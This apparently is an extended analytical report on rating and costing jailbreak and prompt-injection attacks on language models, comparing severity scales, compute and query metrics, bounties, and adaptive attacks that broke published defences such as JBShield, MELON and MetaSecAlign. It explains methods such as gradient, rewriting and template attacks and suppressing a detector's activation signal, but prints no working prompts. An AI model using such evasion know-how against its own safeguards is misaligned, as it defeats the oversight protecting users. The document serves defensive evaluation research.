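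Smart-card evaluators can also save time by testing samples that give them more access than a real attacker would have, an approach that could suit AI testing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has its own smart-card version of the method, with rules for "open samples" and samples whose secrets the evaluator already knows. The rules also cover how to rate the resulting attack, given the extra access. A tester who can switch off a chatbot's filter to study the model behind it needs to correct the attack's rating in a similar way.

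### RAND's attacker classes

Describing whole attackers avoids having to score each attack. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) took this approach at the research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is about preventing the theft of a model's parameters. They sort attacks into five classes of "operational capacity":

| Class | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
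| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

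The classes also differ in what attackers start with, from nothing in OC1 to state infrastructure in OC5. Each class has a matching security level for the defender, so a company at level 3 should be able to stop most attacks from OC3 and below.

These classes are much easier to picture than a total of 23 points, and they extend to more capable attackers. OC4 and OC5 would get the same scores for time and expertise in the Common Criteria table, because neither row distinguishes a year from a decade or ten experts from a thousand. But RAND's classes describe the wrong skills for jailbreaks. The consultant might know nothing about breaking into networks, and someone who is good at that may be a mediocre jailbreaker.

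The classes also rest on the assumption that skill, staff and money rise together. FAR.AI's $58 search of Grok 4.5 fits well within the OC1 budget, but it drew on a collection of techniques FAR.AI had already assembled. A lone amateur who obtained that collection would have the money of one class and some of the skill of a higher one. AI models that do part of the attacker's work further weaken the link between skill, staff and money.

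### Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks

In mid-2026 Anthropic proposed a scale specifically for jailbreaks, following a brief suspension of Claude Fable 5 under US export controls. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic took the suspension as evidence that the industry had no consistent way to assess a jailbreak. Anthropic is working on a shared version with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

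The draft from Anthropic, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
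- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0. IT Brief New Zealand describes a middle step for techniques that a standard red-team effort would find.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but cannot lower it.

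Anthropic separates two skills that the expertise row in Common Criteria would combine. It counts hacking skill under capability gain and skill with language models under ease of weaponization. If a jailbreak produces many supposed exploits and only an expert can pick out the few that work, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply that judgement. The same jailbreak can require almost no skill with language models. A claim that an attack needs "an expert" therefore has to specify the kind of expert.

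The scale also separates the resources needed to use a jailbreak from those needed to develop it. Assessors score ease of weaponization as though the attacker already had the technique, and discoverability covers how hard it is to get. But half of the scale measures what the attacker gains, so the total doesn't measure the resources an attack requires. A jailbreak that scores one point more for capability gain and one point less for discoverability than another has the same total, although it is harder to obtain.

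A rating can also change even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output scores 0 for capability gain.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, later proposed a CVSS-style rating, Ferreira reported on 10 November 2026 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The rating grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

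### Do raters agree?

Anthropic's draft has worked examples but no test of whether independent assessors would reach the same level. Such agreement has been hard to get with CVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) asked 196 CVSS users to score software flaws and found that they disagreed on parts of the score even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 of the users, 68% gave a different severity rating to a flaw they had already rated. CVSS has had official definitions and worked examples for many years, so a new scale with vaguer terms will probably do no better at first.

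Raters may also have a stake in the result. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that when FAR.AI reports jailbreaks, AI companies listen but "contest severity" and set their own timetables for fixes. A shared scale would show where the two sides differ, for example if the company gives a jailbreak 1 for breadth and the finder gives it 3, but it wouldn't settle who is right. Common Criteria handles this by having a national authority oversee the laboratories and give guidance on scoring, but no comparable authority exists for jailbreaks.

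### Does adding the points make sense?

Even if every rater agreed, the total might not mean much. Grades such as "proficient" and "expert" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. To add them up, somebody has to choose a number for each grade. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for different technologies.

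The choice of point values can decide which of two attacks counts as harder. Suppose one attack takes an expert a month and another takes a layman three months, and neither needs anything else that scores points. Both total 10, which is Enhanced-Basic. If the committee had given experts 5 points instead of 6, the order of the expertise levels would be the same, but the expert's attack would total 9 and drop to Basic while the layman's stayed at 10. *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar objection to CVSS, arguing that its formula treats ordinal grades as measured quantities and that its designers never justified this.

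Adding scores makes sense on a logarithmic scale such as bits, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. Points on the Common Criteria time scale instead rise almost in proportion to the time, at roughly one for every seven to eleven days. Doubling the time from one week to two adds 1 point, while doubling it from three months to six adds 7.

Skill and time don't add up the way the price of a machine and a month's rent do, so a proportional scale would suit them less well. An expert's wages for six months are six times the wages for one month, but the table gives 6 points for expertise in both cases. The factors can also replace one another, as Common Criteria acknowledges, since an expert may finish in days what takes a layman months. The evaluator then has to find the cheapest combination, and the points are little help with that.

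Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", which is a better basis for adding scores. Adding them would be valid if one point stood for about the same multiple of risk on every axis, but the draft gives no evidence that it does. The special rule for capability gain is also a sign that addition alone isn't enough, since without it a useless jailbreak would still score points for being public and easy to use.

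Attackers can be graded on each factor without adding the grades into a total. Common Criteria already lets developers describe attackers factor by factor, for instance as experts with specialised equipment. For the hypothetical jailbreak, the description would be one person with years of prompting experience but no training in machine learning, working for six weeks with public information, a dozen accounts and a laptop. This fits on one line, and a reader who disagrees about how much the accounts matter can still use the rest, which isn't possible with only a total of 10 or 27.

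## Counting compute, queries, data and money

Evaluators have to grade an attacker's expertise, but they can count the compute, queries, data and money an attack uses. Each of these matters for some safeguards and hardly at all for others.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the attacker's processors carry out. It matters most when the attacker has a copy of the model and either retrains it or uses its internal states to search for a prompt that works. Researchers who study retraining often count training steps instead. Someone who types jailbreaks into a chatbot uses almost no compute of their own.

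Queries matter mainly when a company hosts the model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) points out that every extra query gives the company another chance to notice the attack.

Data means the examples an attacker has to collect before training a model, so it matters mainly for relearning and tampering attacks. A jailbreaker may need no data beyond the request.

Money can buy some of the other three, which makes it the obvious unit for comparing different kinds of attack, but there is no fixed exchange rate. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ran published jailbreaks against several models, with at most five attempts per request. Google's open model Gemma 4 took 1.94 attempts per request on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 2.60, but the attempts on Gemma used 7,979 tokens (words or parts of words) per request, compared with 3,535 for GPT-5.2. Which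 model takes more resources to attack therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts attempts or tokens.

More of one resource may also fail to make up for a lack of another. To test whether compute could replace access, Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on a small open model and then tried them on a larger one. The prompts worked on 15% of the HarmBench requests. The rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further computation on the small model gave the attacker almost no benefit.

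### Development cost and running cost

An attacker spends resources once to develop an attack and again each time they use it. If development takes *D* units of a resource and each use takes *r*, the average over *n* uses is *D*/*n* + *r* units per use.

The consultant in the Common Criteria example found a universal jailbreak in six weeks. If her time is worth $4,000 a week and each use of the jailbreak costs 10 cents in model fees, the first harmful answer costs $24,000.10. The average cost per answer falls to $24.10 over a thousand answers and to about 12 cents over a million. If the company doubled the time needed to find the jailbreak, the average over a million answers would rise only to about 15 cents. If it made each use cost a dollar, that average would rise to about $1.02, but the cost of the first answer would barely change.

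*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* first tried 30 jailbreaks on 50 requests, for a total of 1,500 trials, and ranked the jailbreaks by how often they worked. It then attacked GPT-5.2 with 100 new requests. Trying the jailbreaks in ranked order succeeded within five attempts on 77% of these requests, compared with 19% in random order. Spread over the 100 new requests, the ranking took 15 trials per request, but for an attacker with 10,000 requests it would take only 0.15 per request.

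A new safeguard can make part of this investment worthless. When the researchers added Meta's filter LlamaGuard to GPT-5.2, trying jailbreaks in the old ranked order succeeded within five attempts on only 19% of requests, and the jailbreak that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten. A method that updated the order as results came in and took suggestions from a language model reached 34.6%. The outdated ranking therefore caused some of the drop, and the filter caused the rest.

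### Reading the cost from a bounty

Inventing an attack mostly takes people's time, which is hard to count directly but can be estimated from the payment they will accept for the work. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a weakness in it, which covers both developing the attack and using it once. Schechter argued that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but added in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

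Schechter proposed using rewards to measure the cost of breaking a system. If a tester sells a working attack for $10,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so breaking the system costs at most $10,000. If a developer offers $10,000 for every new weakness, fixes each one reported, and then stops receiving reports, Schechter concludes that breaking the system costs at least $10,000. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys, and he considered this a reassuring minimum for the cost of breaking them.

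The developer can avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it over time. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives the example of a reward that starts at $100 and grows by $24 a day, reaching $436 after two weeks without a report. A tester who has found a weakness could wait for a higher reward, but someone else might report it first.

The minimum is less reliable than the maximum. Ozment notes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because testers also consider risk and the trouble of making a claim. A tester gets nothing if the search fails, so someone who expects a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000 has no financial reason to spend more than $10,000 on the attempt. The reward may therefore go unclaimed because nobody tried anything more expensive. Keeping the offer open can also be expensive. Ozment points out that a developer who wants to advertise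 a level of $20,000 has to keep paying $20,000 for each new weakness.

AI companies' bounties don't yet meet Schechter's conditions. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. OpenAI chooses which applicants can take part, so an unclaimed reward wouldn't show whether the people it turned away could have found a jailbreak. The security company Gray Swan offers a total of $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). That total doesn't show what it costs to break any one model.

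### From queries to operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, rather than in money. Running a language model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working backwards through the model to calculate how changes to the input would affect the output takes about twice as many operations.

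They applied this to three published attacks. The template attack, JailBroken, puts the request into one of eight stock framings. The rewriting attack, PAIR, has a second language model reword the request after each refusal. The gradient attack, GCG, uses the target model's internal calculations to adjust a string of characters attached to the request, so the attacker needs a copy of the target model.

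After every step, a judge model with 8 billion parameters decides whether the answer is harmful, and its operations also count. With a target of the same size and the paper's average text lengths, a step of the template attack takes about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) for the answer and about 32 TFLOPs for the judge. The rewriting attack adds the second model's operations. A gradient step adds the equivalent of 131 short runs through the target, or about 210 TFLOPs, mostly to compare 128 possible changes.

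The attacker gets up to ten steps per request and stops at the first success. For each limit on the number of steps, the risk-compute curve plots the share of requests that succeeded (the risk) against the average compute spent per request. Suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs, 40% of requests succeed at the first step and another 20% at the second. With a limit of one step, the average is 10 TFLOPs and the risk is 40%. With a limit of two, only the remaining 60% of requests need the second step, so the average is 16 TFLOPs and the risk is 60%.

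The curve gives two summary figures. "Compute to 50% risk" is the average compute per request at the first tested limit where at least half the requests have succeeded, which is 16 TFLOPs in the example. That average includes requests that failed, so the compute per success is higher. Dividing 16 by the success rate of 0.6 gives about 27 TFLOPs per success.

"Average efficiency" is the risk an attacker gains per TFLOP, averaged over the curve. It is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. The paper's formula divides the area under the curve by total compute once, which would give an average risk, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP and are consistent with dividing by total compute twice.

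### What the measurements found

The study covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It used the 200 requests in HarmBench and the 100 in a similar benchmark, JailbreakBench, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. The table gives the compute (in TFLOPs) to 50% risk on HarmBench for eight of the models.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
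| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The four Tulu 3 models are successive stages of one model's training. SFT trains the base model on example answers, DPO then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and RLVR trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check. The SFT version resisted attacks best, and both later stages made them easier. The template attack's success rate within ten steps rose from 50% after SFT to 90% after RLVR.

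On the DPO version, the rewriting attack had a higher success rate within ten steps than the template attack (75% of requests versus 67%), but the template attack reached 50% risk with about half as much compute. The gradient attack needed about 13 times as much compute as the template attack and ended at only 52%.

Qwen3 4B SafeRL had extra safety training against attacks in ordinary language. The rewriting and template attacks needed somewhat more compute against it than against the original model. The gradient attack needed less, and it reached 50% risk, which it had not done on the original model. The compute needed also depended on the kind of harm. On the SafeRL model, the template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime.

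Model size produced the largest contrast. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

Much of this contrast comes from the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size. By the paper's formulas and average text lengths, a gradient step uses about five times as much compute on the larger model, while a template step uses only about 1.1 times as much, because most of its compute goes to the judge. The average number of steps must therefore have risen about fourfold for the gradient attack and 2.5-fold for the template attack. Without the judge, total compute would have risen roughly 60-fold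 for the gradient attack and 40-fold for the template attack. The success rates within ten steps still support a weaker version of the conclusion, since they fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and from 99% to 94% for the template attack.

JailbreakBench gave almost the same ranking of models, with rises of 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold for the two attacks. Some of JailbreakBench's requests come from HarmBench, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent benchmarks would be.

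### How large is 521 TFLOPs?

The gradient attack on the DPO model is among the most compute-intensive in the table, but it takes only 521 TFLOPs, which is about 5.2 × 10^14 operations, or 2^49. A graphics processor (GPU) that does 10^14 operations per second would need about five seconds.

The real attacks took much longer. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a gradient run on one model with 200 requests took three to ten GPU-hours, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. FLOPs count only arithmetic, but a GPU also spends time moving parameters through memory and is often partly idle because a model generates its answer one token at a time. At $1 per GPU-hour, 180 seconds would cost 5 cents, so a request is cheap by either measure.

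The published compute totals may also be too low. With the text lengths in the paper, a single gradient step on an 8-billion-parameter target should take about 246 TFLOPs, but the total for the base Tulu 3 model is 59 TFLOPs. The template attack should take at least 36 TFLOPs, but its total is 9. Both totals are too low by a factor of about four. An English token averages about four characters, so the lengths may be in characters but mislabelled as tokens, in which case the totals are right. If the totals are wrong, the five seconds becomes about 20, still well short of the measured time.

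A larger omission is human labour. The study doesn't count the work of devising the template attack's eight framings or inventing the gradient method. The template attack needs the fewest resources by the study's count partly because nearly all the effort went into developing it. None of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence, and the authors expect adaptive attacks to make the models look weaker.

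The scale of the tests is another limit. The largest target had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. "Not reached" in the table means only that the attack didn't reach 50% within ten steps, and an attacker with a copy of the model could run thousands. The results also depend on an automated judge.

### Counting queries or dollars instead

Menon and Cheng prefer to count queries because a defender can see them. They give a failed attack a score of 0 and a successful one a score of 1 − 0.2(*K*/*N*)², where *K* is the number of queries after the first and *N* is the most the attack may use. The average score over all requests is a success rate with a penalty for using more queries. The penalty lowered the rewriting attack's rate from 60% to 48% on the open model Zephyr, and the gradient attack's rate from 54% to 45.3% on Vicuna, another open model.

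The discount is scaled to each attack's own limit, which was 250 steps for the gradient attack and 20 for the rewriting attack, so a success that uses all 20 steps loses the same fifth of its score as one that uses all 250. The rewriting attack lost exactly a fifth of its success rate on all three models because the researchers ran it for the full 20 steps every time, so the figure doesn't measure how early it succeeded. Counting the gradient attack's steps as chances of detection is also doubtful, since the attacker runs them on a private copy and needs to send only the finished prompt to a hosted model.

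An attack that takes fewer queries can still cost more. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* had a language model choose the order of jailbreaks for each request, which reduced the average number of attempts on GPT-5.2 from 2.60 to 2.50. Choosing the order took 11,885 tokens per request, mostly reused from earlier requests, while the attack itself took 3,357. This might suit an attacker who fears a ban, but probably not one who pays for tokens.

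Dollar figures can include such extra work at its market price. Timm and colleagues use expected spending per universal jailbreak for FAR.AI's leaderboard. Dollar figures change when a provider changes its prices, even if the safeguard stays the same.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) avoids converting between units. It divides an attack's average budget, in whatever unit suits the attack, by its success rate, and compares the result with that for the same model undefended. The paper's defence, which trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before answering, reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. If an attacker used the same budget per request with and without the defence, each success would take about 5.2 times as much. The ratio doesn't depend on the unit, but it leaves out the starting budget, so a rise from 5 cents to 26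 cents gives the same ratio as one from $50,000 to $260,000.

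## Adaptive attacks and published jailbreak defences

The compute, queries and money an attacker uses measure a defence's strength only if the attack is suited to that defence. An attack that the defence was built to stop will probably fail even with a lot of resources, and the failure reveals little about the resources a better attack would need.

### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. The attacker may choose a method after reading how the defence works, or may keep revising prompts based on the defended system's replies. A static attack is the same against every defence, and running it for longer makes it larger but not adaptive.

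The defence JBShield inspects an open model's internal activations for two signals, one for a harmful request and one for a jailbreak, and blocks a prompt only if both are strong. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using several variants of the gradient attack GCG, with at most 600 steps per request. A variant that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded on 6 of 100 requests, because JBShield caught nearly every prompt it produced. A variant that only suppressed the harmful-request signal succeeded on 47.

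The final attack did both and broke 47 of the 100 requests, the same number as the earlier attack, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing which signal to suppress. The final attack's published success rate is higher, 53.4% compared with 50.0%, because the published rates exclude requests for which the search found no candidate prompt.

JBShield's designers had already tested it against an attack they considered adaptive, and reported a 0% attack success rate. Derya and Sunar point out that the designers neither described that attack in detail nor published its code. So a defence paper that mentions "adaptive attacks" may not have tested the attacks that could break the defence.

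Attackers can waste extra computation even when there is no defence to adapt to. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two ways of planting instructions in data that an AI agent reads. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG took about 1.5 hours per run and succeeded 23.0% of the time. TAP, an attack in which GPT-5 writes and refines ordinary sentences, took about 0.6 hours and succeeded 44.6% of the time. In a smaller test, GCG did no worse when it chose its changes at random, so white-box access had gained the attacker little. The hours don't include the cost of running GPT-5, so TAP's cost advantage may be smaller.

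### Earlier defences for image classifiers

Researchers who defended image classifiers had already run into the same problem. In their 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of them made it hard to calculate how a small change to the image would affect the classifier's answer, for instance by adding randomness. The classifier still made mistakes, but the standard attack relied on this calculation and could no longer find them, and running it for more steps would not have helped. Athalye and his colleagues replaced the calculation with approximations that worked, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

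Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks, but these often failed to target the defence's weak point. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more defences, although their designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide recommends checking whether an attack has run for long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. If it does, the original rate depended partly on where the researchers stopped. The check can show that an attack was too short, but it can't show that an attack had the wrong objective, because extra steps may not help such an attack either.

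### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues extended these papers' work on image classifiers to language models, testing twelve defences. Some of the defences add instructions around the user's text, and others train the model on known attacks. The rest use a separate filter or a check that relies on a secret. The researchers tested only two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injections.

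The researchers used four families of attack, all of which propose a prompt, score the result, keep the best prompts and revise them:

- Gradient attacks such as GCG need white-box access. The researchers consider them unreliable for language models and ran one only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. This attacker received the method section of the defence's own paper, and its scores drew on the target's word probabilities. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per example.
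- In the search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising prompts so far, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It works from the target's replies, although for filters the researchers also gave it the filter's verdict and confidence.
- Human red-teaming took the form of an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The trained attacker broke RPO on 98% of HarmBench requests and Circuit Breakers on 100%. The table compares earlier and later results for five defences. JBShield's results come from Derya and Sunar. MELON and PIGuard both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their earlier figures come from Nasr and colleagues' own run of a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that handle tasks such as email and travel.

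| Defence | How it works | Earlier attack success | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 2%, in its own paper | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a second model from repeating a secret | Near zero, in its own paper | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0%, fixed attack | 89% |
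| PIGuard | Filters the data the agent reads | 0%, fixed attack | 71% |
| JBShield | Looks for two signals in the model's activations | 0%, in its own paper | 47 of 100 requests |

A low attack success rate can be due to the model rather than the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would also have scored 0%. The search attack succeeded on 75% of the same scenarios.

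Results for MELON also show roughly how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and could learn only from replies, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code.

The headline figures don't show some differences in the effort attacks required. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with a prompting defence called Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate PIGuard's effect, and attacks took at least three and a half times as many queries with it as with no defence. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%.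 Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches per scenario would break that model too, and note that results vary a lot between searches.

People did better than the search attack. On each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 reached 75%. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of their 800 queries, so they would have passed the doubling check even though they missed attacks that people found. The contestants didn't know that some challenges had a defence, so they could adapt only to what they saw.

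The prizes came to about $500 per challenge, which excludes the unpaid time of contestants who won nothing. A defence could make contestants work much harder without stopping them all. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. It made no such difference when the agent ran on GPT-5.

### The attackers that defence papers allow

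Recent papers on defences assume very different attackers. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to work out what a user intends before answering (*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*). Luo and Han (2026) compared 15 existing defences, alone and in combination (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*). He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to check that each action follows from the user's task, a method they call RETA (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). After their attack on JBShield, Derya and Sunar introduced a detector, RTV, which compares activations across several layers of the model.

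AI companies have also published tests of their own models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI used to train and test GPT-5.6. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used groups of AI agents to attack Gemini and several open models.

| Paper | Access | Knowledge of the defence | Queries or steps | Compute | Human work on the attack |
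|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | Mostly chat; fine-tuning for one attack | Attacks not redesigned for it | At most 200 steps in one attack | Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | Reused published attacks |
| Luo and Han | Chat, one message per try | Attacks not redesigned for it | 5 to 80 queries per request | No limit set | Reused 19 published attacks |
| Derya and Sunar (RTV) | White-box | Complete | 600 steps per request | 13-fold increase for the strongest attack | Designed new attacks |
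| He and colleagues | Black-box | Everything except secret credentials | No limit set | No limit set | Reused six published methods |
| Wallace and colleagues | Black-box, often with word probabilities | Learned from replies | "Limited", no number | Similar to a late training stage of a GPT-5 model | Built and trained the attacker |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Black-box | Learned from replies | 320 queries per scenario | 16 AI agents | Built the agent system |

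None of these threat models limits or counts human time, although Derya and Sunar went through three attack designs before settling on one for JBShield.

On the models trained by Yeo and colleagues, no attack succeeded on more than 49% of requests. But they left out several well-known attacks, including GCG, because these had succeeded less than half the time on undefended models. Standard GCG had also failed against JBShield, but a modified version then broke it. They limited another attack, called Adaptive Attack, to 200 steps because its success usually levels off early, but a good defence might make it level off later. The attack's name is confusing because its inventors adapted it to particular models, not to later defences.

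Luo and Han set one query limit for each type of attack, so competing attacks of the same type got the same number of tries. Stock templates got 5 queries per request, prompts prepared on other models got 15, disguised requests got 36, and attacks written by a language model got 80. Luo and Han also sent each harmful request the same number of times without an attack.

On the older open model Vicuna, sending the plain request 80 times succeeded on 98% of requests, more than any of the four attacks written by a language model, which succeeded on 70% to 91%. On GPT-4o, repetition succeeded on only 11%, so the best attack's 87% was a large improvement.

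The limits still differ between types of attack, and they count only queries to the target, so preparing prompts on another model or running a language model to write them doesn't count towards them. Luo and Han also chose which attacks to run against the defences by their success on undefended models, which may have left out the attacks best suited to a particular defence.

### The case for the defence authors

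Adaptive testing takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG in its original form takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string. They ran six adaptive attacks on two models, testing each model with no defence and with each of eight defences separately. With 40 test cases, this took 4,320 separate searches. Using all 420 cases from their static tests would have taken 45,360, which they considered too much computation to be practical.

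Some defences were also designed for a narrower attacker than the one that broke them. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt, and MetaSecAlign was trained against stock attack templates on models that don't use tools. Under Carlini and colleagues' guide, a break outside the stated threat model doesn't refute the claim. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found that MetaSecAlign stopped all or nearly all template attacks, which supports the narrow claim, but didn't stop an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

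This is only a partial excuse. MetaSecAlign's paper reported a 2% attack success rate for agents that do use tools, and MELON failed in 76% of scenarios even when the attacker didn't know the hidden prompt.

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested are not a fair sample, because they leave out some of the more resistant ones. The paper skipped systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The attack success rate of over 90% for most of the tested defences does not cover them.

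### Defences that have held up since October 2025

Ordinary program code has also withstood adaptive attacks where models failed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) hid secrets in a model's instructions and had an AI attacker try to extract them over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding application, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well when the program can be told in advance what to block. It would be much harder to apply to jailbreaks, because dangerous instructions can take so many forms.

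Detectors that read a model's activations have done fairly well in their designers' own tests. The strongest attack on RTV succeeded 7% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports attack success rates of at most 19% against its detector under three attacks adapted to it, compared with an average of 74% against earlier defences. JBShield also did well when its designers attacked it, so these results are weak evidence until outsiders have tested the detectors.

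With RETA defending Qwen3-4B, six attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average, and none exceeded 7.5%. The same attacks averaged only 32.1% on the undefended model, although He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because that model was already vulnerable on them. Attacks that fail two-thirds of the time on easy cases are a weak test of a defence. The sample is also small, so the highest rate of 7.5%, or three cases out of 40, is compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

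He and colleagues also report that successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. These figures come close to measuring the effort an attack takes, but RETA's median is based on about seven successes, and what counts as a round differs between attacks.

OpenAI put far more computation into its attacker, GPT-Red, which found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than human contestants had. People therefore no longer have the clear lead over automated attacks that they had in Nasr and colleagues' contest. Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts in scenarios from the same human contest, although an attacker who kept trying would have a better chance.

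GPT-5.6 also had an advantage in this test because OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues kept the strongest attacks and some whole categories of task out of the training. On these held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

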